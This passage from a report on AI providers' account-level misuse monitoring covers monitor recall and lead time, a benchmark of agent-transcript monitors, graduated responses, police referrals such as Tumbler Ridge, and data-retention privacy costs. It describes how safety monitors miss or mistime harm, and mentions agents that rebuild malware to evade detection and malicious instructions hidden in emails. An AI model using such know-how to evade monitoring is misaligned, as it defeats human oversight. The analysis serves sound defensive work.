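A provider can also use tips from other companies to roughly estimate its monitor's recall. Suppose tips lead it to 50 attackers, and the monitor had already flagged 10 of them. That suggests a recall of about 20%, so if the monitor has found 200 attackers in all, there may be about 1,000 on the service. The true recall is probably lower, because an attacker careless enough to attract another company's attention is also easier for the monitor to find.

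Planted test accounts avoid some of this bias because the provider knows which ones are simulating attackers. Some testers research consenting or fictional targets over several weeks, as an attacker might, while others do a recruiter's ordinary work. If the monitor flags 20 of 25 simulated attackers, its estimated recall is 80%, though with so few accounts the true figure could plausibly be from about 61% to 91%. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

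Planted accounts can also reveal that the monitor isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The classifiers were meant to block help with biological weapons, not to detect reconnaissance, but a single test request on each platform could have revealed the gap. Gaps in coverage lower recall. A monitor that catches 95% of attackers where it runs, but runs on only 80% of accounts, catches 76% overall if attackers are spread evenly.

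Outsiders can plant accounts too. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reporting harmful answers through OpenAI's EU reporting form. That test measured how OpenAI handles reports. Outsiders could test reconnaissance detection the same way only if they could tell whether a monitor had flagged them, and providers often have good reason not to tell suspicious users. An auditor would therefore need access to the alert records, and ideally would choose which accounts to examine without the provider's help.

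### Measuring lead time

An alert that arrives after the attack still counts towards recall, so a provider also needs to measure lead time. If the monitor flags the finance director's impersonator on a Friday and the call comes the following Tuesday, the lead time is four days.

Average lead time can mislead. Suppose one monitor catches two attackers in ten, each 30 days before the attack, and another catches eight in ten, each five days before. The first has the longer average among the attackers it catches. But if missed attackers count as zero days, the median over all ten is zero for the first monitor and five days for the second. Comparisons should also hold the false positive rate constant, because a provider can lengthen its lead time by lowering the threshold and flagging more innocent people.

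The date of the attack is often missing, because a successful ban or warning prevents the attack and the provider may never hear of a crime that happens anyway. Replay can partly solve this problem by comparing the new monitor's first alert with the date of the original ban. An alert three weeks before the ban is a measurable improvement, even if nobody knows when the attack would have happened.

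One case with known dates involves violence rather than reconnaissance. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that in June 2025, OpenAI's systems detected the account of the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The company banned the account but did not inform the police. In February 2026, according to Canadian police, the suspect killed eight people. The detection came about eight months before the attack, a far longer lead time than most fraud investigators could expect, but it did not prevent the killings.

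OpenAI later judged the same account by new rules and said it would now refer the account to the police, according to AI CERTs. This single case shows that the new threshold would catch that account, but not how many harmless users the company would also report. To find out, OpenAI would have to apply the new rules to other accounts it flagged in 2025, including those whose owners never hurt anyone.

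### A benchmark that treats early warnings as mistakes

The most detailed public test of timing is the October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, who used its set of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work to test 17 monitor configurations. Some transcripts involve harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests, and others malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email.

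For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one transcript, the agent searches for a company's staff portal, drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen financial data at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a monitor that first flags the draft gets no credit.

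Several monitors separated harmful from harmless transcripts well. On split tasks, a monitor that judged the agent's latest action in light of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.95. With thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of harmless transcripts, it caught 94% of the harmful ones, but its first flag came inside the window in at most 43%. The monitor with the best timing, which picked out suspicious passages and then judged only those, reached 50%. That dropped to 38% when the researchers set its threshold in advance using separate harmless transcripts.

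Nearly all the badly timed flags were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, searching for a target's credentials or profiling a private individual from public pages. Their labelling instructions deliberately excluded unsent drafts and reconnaissance of public sources from the harm window. Two other flags fell on steps that were already harmful, and one had no good explanation.

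This scoring makes sense for a monitor that interrupts an agent, because stopping work at the first web search would make the agent useless. But a provider looking for reconnaissance would want many of the flags that the benchmark scores as too early.

An evaluation can't simply count early flags as successes. When the researchers inserted steps from harmless tasks into matching harmful ones, 94 of the 582 resulting transcripts contained two nearly identical requests in a row, often because both tasks opened with the same reconnaissance. A flag on that opening step looks correct or mistaken depending on whether the transcript ends in theft or a sales report.

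Allowing 10% of innocent accounts to be flagged is also much too generous for a large service. It would mean 10 million false alarms in the example with 100 million accounts. The main monitoring model could not meet a stricter limit of 2% in five of its six core results. These monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10, so if 3% of harmless transcripts receive a 10, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 3% of harmless transcripts.

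To test for reconnaissance, researchers would have to start the window earlier, at the point where a careful reviewer who didn't know how the conversation ended would first want to look more closely. They would also need harmless transcripts from people who research others for a living. They could then credit the monitor for flagging a fraudster early only if it didn't flag a recruiter who asked the same opening questions.

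## Acting on suspicion before a harmful request appears

When a monitor flags an account early, the user hasn't yet asked for anything a model should refuse, and may never do so. A ban at that point would often punish someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a recruiter. A provider can instead start with milder measures and move to harsher ones if the evidence grows.

### Eight possible responses

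| Response | Evidence it should require | Harm to an innocent user | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Several weak signals about one target | Staff or models read more of their conversations | Stop, and delete the extra records |
| Stricter safeguards for the account | The same signals, and a likely attack that the safeguards would hinder | Some ordinary requests fail | Lift the restriction |
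| A question about purpose, identity or profession | Innocent explanations that an answer could confirm | Annoyance, and perhaps handing over documents | Accept the answer and delete the documents |
| Removing a tool | Signs that this tool serves the suspected attack | Work that depends on the tool stops | Restore the tool |
| Suspension | Different kinds of evidence that together make an attack likely | Lost work, files or income | Restore the account, though not the lost time |
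| Warning the likely target | An identifiable target who could prevent the harm | The target may guess who the user is | Send a correction, which may not end the suspicion |
| Sharing indicators with other companies | Confirmed misuse, and details specific to the actor | Other companies may close the user's accounts without explanation | Send every recipient a retraction |
| Referral to police | A credible danger to someone, or evidence of a serious crime | A police visit, an arrest or a criminal record | Barely possible |

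The order is approximate. For instance, a warning that doesn't identify the user can do less harm than a suspension.

Under closer monitoring, a model might reread the account's record every day instead of every week. The user doesn't notice, so nobody complains if the monitoring goes on too long. A provider should therefore set an end date when the monitoring starts.

OpenAI already uses stricter safeguards of this kind for violence and self-harm. ChatGPT can use short "safety summaries" of worrying things a user said earlier to answer more carefully. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, this improved safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary is wrong, an innocent user will find the model guarded and won't know why. A narrower safeguard for reconnaissance could let the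 model keep answering questions about the finance director but refuse to write anything in her name.

An attacker can lie when a provider asks what their research is for. The lie is still useful because a reviewer can compare it with what the attacker does next. Asking also reveals that the provider is suspicious, so the provider may prefer to have the model ask in passing, as a human assistant would.

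Warning the target can help even if the actor has already moved to another service. A warning to a company needs few details. The provider can tell the company's finance department that somebody may impersonate an executive, and that staff should confirm payment changes by calling a number they already have. Private individuals are harder to warn safely. If a provider mistakes a woman checking on her violent former partner for a stalker and warns him, he learns that she is looking for him. The police or a victims' organisation would probably handle these warnings better than an AI company.

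Indicators are details that another company can use to recognise the same actor, such as an email address, a web domain or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Some of them go out of date quickly. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until they didn't. The old fingerprints would then no longer match the malware. Patterns of behaviour last longer but fit more innocent people. A provider that shares a suspicion should say how confident it is and when recipients should delete the entry. Otherwise, recipients may ban someone on evidence that didn't justify a ban on the provider's own service. The law also limits what the provider can disclose.

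### How human review works

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how staff review what the actor did and how, identify who was responsible where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts involved. OpenAI describes its own review process in more detail in its rules on violence. Reviewers see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns of behaviour over time. They work in secure systems that limit their access to user information. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, they pass it to investigators, who examine it at greater length and rate the risk by structured criteria.

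Neither company explains how its reviewers test innocent explanations. One sound method is to write down each explanation and ask what else the account would contain if that explanation were true. A reviewer who starts from an alert will tend to read everything as confirming it, so a second person could read the same record without knowing the first reviewer's opinion.

The more harm a response can do, the more people should have to approve it. An analyst acting alone could start closer monitoring, but a suspension should need a colleague's agreement. A police referral should also involve a lawyer and, if the danger is violence, somebody trained to assess threats. OpenAI says mental health and behavioural experts help with its difficult cases.

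Careful review takes time that providers may not have. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it has to review. Even an explicit threat can take days to reach the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, relays a press report about a Claude user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday.

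### The finance director's account, step by step

On the second Friday, the user asks how the finance director's company approves payments. The monitor flags four requests about one obscure person and queues the account for review. The reviewer can see the conversations, recordings, billing details and account age, and she checks the innocent explanations.

| Explanation | What else the account would probably contain | What the reviewer finds |
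|---|---|---|
| The user is a recruiter | Research on other candidates | Nobody else |
| The user organises conferences | Other speakers' talks | Only the director's |
| The user is an unpaid supplier | An invoice or a complaint | Neither |
| The user sells payment software | A product description or a draft proposal | Neither so far |

This evidence is inconclusive because the account is new and a consultant may write the proposal later or in another program. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of an attack at 10%. She orders two weeks of daily monitoring and has the model refuse to write in the director's name.

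On Monday, the user returns and the model asks what the research is for. He says he sells payment software. If he then uploads a brochure and asks for a proposal addressed to the director, the reviewer can close the case, lift the restriction and delete her notes.

Suppose he instead uploads a fourth recording and asks which phrases the director uses with her staff. This doesn't fit his story well, so the reviewer turns off audio uploads. The next day, the user asks for a message in which the director tells a named clerk to pay a new supplier before noon and not to call her. The model refuses. With a colleague's approval, the reviewer suspends the account, and the provider warns the company the same day. The provider can then report the attempted fraud to the police and, as far as the law permits, give the user's email address to voice-cloning services.

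He may also never come back, because he already has what he needs and will make the call with a voice from another service. A 10% chance of fraud doesn't justify a suspension, which would achieve nothing now. That chance may justify a warning that doesn't mention him, since a false alarm would at worst make a few clerks spend time confirming payments.

### Banning early or watching longer

An early ban ends the model's help, but the actor keeps the research and can often return with a new account or go to another company. The ban also gives the actor a hint about what attracted attention. A provider that watches for longer may find other targets and accounts, or discover that the user is innocent, but in the meantime the target is in danger and doesn't know it.

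How long a provider can safely watch a suspicious account before banning it depends on how soon an attack might come. Suppose a missed attack costs $50,000 and a wrongful ban costs $20,000, the invented figures used for setting thresholds. Suppose also that a week of watching would show whether the account is hostile, and that a ban would prevent the attack. If an attacker has a 10% chance of striking during that week, watching costs less on average unless the account is more than 80% likely to be hostile. If the chance of a strike is 50%, an immediate ban costs less once the account is more than about 44% likely to be hostile.

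Some attackers move so quickly that a reviewer who waits until the next morning to look again will be too late. In a breach that Anthropic attributes to suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters, the intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Watching is easier to defend if the provider has stopped supplying what the attack needs and the target has already been warned. The provider should also decide in advance what it is waiting to see. If nothing the user could plausibly do next would change its decision, it has no good reason to keep reading the conversations.

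### Verified access for dual-use work

Some legitimate work looks hostile no matter how long a reviewer watches. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, ask for the same things as criminals. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer programmes that check such users before they start, and then relax some safeguards.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

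| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main evidence | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Proof of security work, such as a testing accreditation | Two weeks |
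| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authority to test such systems, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Most members have to let Anthropic retain their data. It still forbids extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious purpose, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. Rejected applicants can still use the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days.

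Verification doesn't stop someone who steals a verified account, so Anthropic also sets security rules. Organisations that use API keys under Defense Access must replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen AI key for about three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have cut short.

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced authorised testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. After approval, an administrator still has to enable Daybreak and, in most cases, the user has to turn it on for the request. Individuals pass a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and sign in with a physical security key. Those who don't meet the security rules return to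 standard access and can still use ChatGPT, which is much less severe than a ban.

People need a way to reverse even a mild penalty. OpenAI admits that it removed some people's Daybreak Blue access while correcting a technical error in its verification process. It asked them to apply again, and its support staff cannot override the result. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user reports losing access through this error after more than a month, then failing the new check. Support staff said they couldn't restore the user's earlier approval.

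A provider could also verify people who research others for a living by checking investigators' licences or newsrooms' email domains, but a freelance reporter may have neither.

### When providers tell the police

OpenAI's published rules on contacting the police are about violence. In 2025, OpenAI described a small trained team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. Reviewers could contact the police if they judged that somebody was an imminent threat, as Gizmodo reported. The current rule, from April 2026, requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, but it doesn't require the user to have mentioned a target, a means and a time.

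Anthropic has also referred users to the police, but Brinsa points out that its policies don't specify the threshold for a referral, who decides, or how quickly. In its September report, Anthropic says only that it shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate".

According to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. By comparison, governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year. Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for earlier quarters, arrests or the countries involved. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but hasn't committed to publishing such numbers.

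The person impersonating the finance director wouldn't meet OpenAI's rule at any stage, because he wants money and threatens nobody. A provider could still report him for attempted fraud, but neither company has published a threshold for reporting fraud.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Much of the debate about these rules concerns one case. DW reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

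O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They didn't find "credible and imminent planning", so the company banned the account and made no referral. According to press reports relayed by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

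The attacker also had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered this one only after her name became public. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report that ChatGPT advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting. If any of that advice came after the June 2025 ban, the ban did not stop her from getting the model's help.

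In the letter, O'Leary confirmed that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria, and promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on its automated systems' thresholds. OpenAI had begun refining its criteria several months before the letter, and therefore before the shooting. O'Leary didn't mention rechecking accounts that staff had decided not to refer under the old criteria. A provider that lowers its threshold should recheck at least the most serious recent cases, because those users may still be dangerous.

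OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia sued the company in California in September 2026. Weichel reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026) that OpenAI had refused to give the province the conversations. The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) that the company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. Without those records, the public can't tell whether the reviewers misjudged the conversations in June 2025 or correctly applied a rule that was too strict.

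### Arguments over a lower threshold

The best argument for telling the police sooner is that they can find out things a provider can't. Police may know about earlier threats or a gun in the house, and they can visit the person in danger.

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old Florida man who began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, including his former girlfriend's interests and the places she often went. He later wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and local police went to check that she was safe. She told them that he had been harassing her for weeks, and she had kept screenshots. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation.

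Her screenshots made the conversations much harder to dismiss as fantasy. But his threat was explicit and had a date, so even a strict rule would have covered it. The case is good evidence for referring serious threats, but less so for vaguer ones. Tumbler Ridge better supports a lower threshold, since reviewers there saw something alarming but no definite plan.

A mistaken referral can also do lasting damage. According to Edelson, OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days after OpenAI passed on conversations in which he allegedly discussed killing his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida police also received only one side of the conversation. Without the replies,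 an investigator may be unable to tell whether the user was making a real plan or writing a story with the model, so a provider should send both sides wherever the law allows.

Context is hard to judge even when the words are violent. The man who named Anthropic's chief executive told a newspaper he had been joking, and police hadn't arrested him by early September. A woman in Florida was charged with a felony after writing to Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic hadn't confirmed its part in her case. Either person may have been dangerous, but people who expect a police visit may stop describing violent thoughts to a service that could have steered them towards help.

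Nobody outside OpenAI can weigh these harms properly until it publishes how many referrals led police to a real danger and how many didn't. A lower threshold for reporting possible violence seems reasonable when the provider can identify someone at risk and the police can begin with a welfare check instead of an arrest. The case for a lower threshold is much weaker when the provider has seen only reconnaissance. Three transcripts and a list of colleagues give the police almost nothing to investigate. A warning to the finance department could stop the payment without putting an innocent consultant's name in a police file.

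## The privacy costs and how to reduce them

Even if an innocent consultant never ends up in a police file, the provider still has a record of the consultant's requests. To connect four requests about the finance director, an account monitor has to keep something from the first request until the fourth arrives 11 days later. The provider then has a dated history of one person's interest in another. A query-level check doesn't create this history, because it can score each request and then discard it.

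Linking a user's conversations also reveals more than each one does alone. Suppose a man asks about chest pains in March, his employer's sick pay in April and how to write a will in May. Each question is ordinary, but a summary of the account would suggest that he is ill and afraid of dying, which he may not have told his family. The monitor also infers what he intends. If it wrongly infers insurance fraud, that guess is recorded alongside the facts, and he can't correct it because he doesn't know it exists.

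A reviewer may read such a record, and so may people the provider never meant to see it. In March 2023, a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of strangers' conversations. In May 2025, a federal court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. That requirement ended in September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The preservation order didn't affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

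### What the main providers keep

Anthropic applies its strictest retention rule to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Since 9 June 2026, it has kept prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, even for organisations that previously had zero data retention, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models as of November, three named Fable and three named Mythos. Customers can still use older models without retention.

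OpenAI keeps monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from the logs. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists a retention period of 55 days for the Gemini API, the version open to any developer. On its business platform, Google stores prompts logged for abuse monitoring for up to 90 days.

| Service | Usual storage for monitoring | When staff may read the text | Zero data retention |
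|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Covered Models | At least 30 days | For example, after an automated flag | Eligible customers only, for Fable models and for a limited time |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Not under zero retention, apart from suspected child abuse images | With OpenAI's approval |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | After an automated flag | Depends on the features the customer uses |
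| Google's business platform | Up to 90 days | After an automated flag | Only if the customer takes several separate steps |

Google exempts business customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging, and others can ask to opt out. A large bank is more likely to have such an agreement than a three-person newsroom, so customers with more bargaining power tend to get more privacy.

Both companies can keep flagged content longer than any of these periods. Anthropic keeps it beyond 30 days for a safety investigation or if the law requires, and OpenAI, which gives no maximum, does so where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. If Anthropic flags content as breaking its usage policy, it may keep that content for up to two years, even for customers who use Claude Code with zero data retention. For consumer accounts, its 2025 terms also let it keep the classifiers'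 scores for up to seven years. A person whom a monitor flags by mistake therefore loses the protection of the ordinary deletion date, at least until somebody corrects the mistake.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. In the milder form, OpenAI stores the content encrypted and nobody reads it unless the law requires it. In the stricter form, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep and read whatever its classifiers flag if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. OpenAI has to tell the customer in writing beforehand, which is fair to innocent companies but also warns any that are misusing the models.

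Google similarly has a stricter tier of compulsory retention for models it designates "Advanced AI", according to a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

Even "zero" retention leaves some data stored. Under its zero-retention agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results from its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps any uploaded image that appears to show child sexual abuse, so that a person can check it and the company can make the report required by American law. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* says that customers must act in each of several areas to achieve zero retention, so a customer who has turned off one kind of storage may still have another.

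Retention rules also vary by type of request, which leaves gaps in detection. OpenAI keeps no monitoring log of recordings sent to its dedicated transcription service, but it keeps logs of generated speech for up to 30 days and stores custom voices until the customer deletes them. If the user in the invented case had sent the finance director's talks to the transcription service, the transcripts would be missing from the account's history. The lack of a log also protects doctors who use the service to dictate notes about patients.

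Consumers have fewer choices. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Digital Watch's *Anthropic updates Claude’s policy with new data training choices* reports that in 2025 Anthropic asked its consumer users to choose between letting it keep their conversations for training and having them deleted within 30 days. A user worried about surveillance can shorten the retention period but can't reduce it to zero.

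### Who bears the cost

Every user loses some privacy, since the provider can't tell in advance whose first request will matter. In the example with 100 million accounts, the provider would store records on all of them to find 760 attackers. Most users would never notice, and for many the only harm would be a small risk that their records leak.

Recruiters, reporters and investigators lose far more privacy, because their work keeps setting off the same alerts. A reviewer may clear a headhunter in January, but the headhunter's work looks just as suspicious in February. To avoid reading the same innocent conversations again, the provider has to keep a record of the first review, which adds to the data it holds on the headhunter. A reporter may lose more than privacy, because a source who spoke to a newspaper in confidence did not agree to let an AI company's staff read what they said.

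People named in conversations have no choice about whether their data is kept. The monitor is meant to protect the finance director, but it also has to keep her name, her colleagues' names and perhaps recordings of her voice. She benefits if the user turns out to be a fraudster, but if he is a consultant, she gains nothing from appearing in a second company's records. She didn't accept the provider's terms, and she would have no reason to ask the provider for a copy of her data.

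Some people don't know which company has their conversations. The Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic found the names, email addresses and company data of hundreds of people in those conversations, which were in at least a dozen languages. One engineer had exposed working passwords and similar credentials belonging to several Chinese companies. The investigation revealed a serious breach of these people's privacy, but Anthropic's staff could describe it only because they had examined some of the material.

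### Whether monitoring deters lawful questions

People who know that someone may read their questions might stop asking them. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures suddenly made millions of people aware of American government surveillance.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban. Views fell by at least a fifth after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Reading these articles is lawful, and most of the readers were presumably students or people following the news. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found a smaller drop in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the American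 government.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after an event that changed many other things, including what was in the news. They also concern a government that can imprison people, whereas the worst an AI provider can usually do is close an account. But people tell a chatbot far more than they type into an encyclopedia, and reports of police referrals have made it clear that what they say can reach the authorities. The studies suggest that deterrence is likely, but a provider can't use them to estimate how many women will decide not to ask whether a violent former partner has moved nearby.

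Anthropic's retention rule could have provided a more direct test, since it took effect on a known date for customers whose data had not been retained before. The company could measure whether those customers' staff asked fewer sensitive questions afterwards. But it had not stored their earlier questions, so it would have only the classifier results for comparison. Surveying employees before and after such a change would provide more information, without anyone having to read their conversations.

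The evidence that retention discourages whole organisations is firmer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found models with data retention difficult to use. These businesses had lawyers who read the terms. An individual who dislikes the terms is more likely to simply not ask a question, and the provider has no record of that.

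### Anthropic's case for keeping data

The strongest argument for retention in Anthropic's September 2026 report comes from biology, where a classifier alone can't always tell beneficial work from dangerous work. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides for developing painkillers, but the atlas also covered targets that cause paralysis. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons of mass killing, so it let nearly all of this work through, as intended. A stricter classifier would also have blocked the painkiller research.

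A user's wider record can reveal concerns that are not apparent from a single request. Another researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and had Claude help write quarterly progress reports, telling it to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague. Scientists often leave details out of reports, so that instruction alone proves little, but it is more worrying given the rest of the researcher's work and the source of the funding. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology requires evidence about accounts and institutions, and "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention".

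The cases only partly support this argument. The investigation into the chikungunya grant application began with one blocked request, and blocking a request requires no stored history. But much of what Anthropic learned about the platform behind the application seems to have come from accounts outside the zero-retention service that the researchers used. Without those accounts, the company might have known little more than that somebody wanted a grant for dangerous work.

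Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names because exposure could endanger them. Withholding the names is sensible, but the need to do so shows how sensitive the records are. One of the grant applications contained a virologist's central hypothesis and experimental plan, which a rival laboratory would want to see. If a thief or a government obtained the original records, leaving the names out of a public report would not protect the scientists.

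Retaining everybody's questions about other people needs its own justification, even if there is a case for retaining biology conversations. Few users ask for help with viral engineering, and one successful attack could kill a great many people. Almost everyone looks somebody up, and most attacks that follow such research would harm one person or company. Detecting reconnaissance requires context at least as much as detecting biological misuse does, but a provider would have to intrude on many more innocent people for each serious harm it prevented.

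### The customers' objections and two technical replies

In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that its 30-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and might damage its business. The company argues that retention can expose attacks spread over many requests and also protect customers, because a thief using a stolen key is hard to spot without a record of the account's normal traffic.

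The customers mostly accepted that reasoning but objected to who would hold the data. A bank may need new contracts and notices to its clients for every additional company that stores its records. Strict rules also govern who can see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports, so even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is the wrong person to review them.

Privacy advocates worry more about governments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, has urged chatbot companies to resist bulk demands for users' conversations. Good intentions and a 30-day retention limit don't resolve this concern, because a court can order a company to stop deleting conversations, as one did with OpenAI in 2025.

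OpenAI responded to the customers with Private Safety Processing, which it previewed in August 2026. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective, describes how it works. When a classifier or sampling rule selects an interaction for storage, the system encrypts the request and answer and keeps them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but if the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI can't decrypt the text with its key alone. Automated systems then compare related interactions. If they find a problem, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

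This design could catch a sequence of cyberattack questions that each look slightly suspicious. It is less suited to the research on the finance director, because a classifier would have no reason to refer any of the four requests, so they would be stored only if sampled. If the system sampled a hypothetical 10% of requests, it would store at least two of the four about 5% of the time and all four only once in 10,000 cases. A higher rate would find more reconnaissance, but it would also store many more innocent conversations.

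Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic that the customer can keep in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Alerts go directly to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to read the content. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change, since 30-day retention remains the default and the temporary exception doesn't cover Mythos.

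The two companies now largely agree that a monitor needs stored records of past activity, but that the provider doesn't have to own them. They haven't settled who will investigate. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade article on OpenAI's system, considers the design feasible but thinks its results will be hard to verify. He adds that zero retention moves the work of gathering evidence to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes the same point about Anthropic's version, telling security managers that they are now responsible for staffing the alert queue.

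A bank has staff trained to review that queue and a strong reason to stop an employee who is profiling its clients. A company that exists to profile dissidents would receive the same alert and ignore it, or use it to learn what the monitor detects. OpenAI would at least see the alert's category and severity, and could close the account based on those. But its staff couldn't read the conversations to check whether the alert was correct, or to identify the dissidents and warn them.

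Stronger technical guarantees may help with trust, but not with this problem. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing. This processes data in protected hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation lets a customer check which software is running there. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved difficulties. For example, a user who appeals against a ban may have to hand over the text that the system was built to keep private.

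### What European law requires

In the European Union, a provider that monitors accounts must comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It needs a legal basis for using personal data, most likely its "legitimate interests". To rely on this basis, the provider must identify a lawful interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests of the people affected. The regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, so the first requirement is easy to meet. Whether the provider meets the other two depends on how the monitor works.

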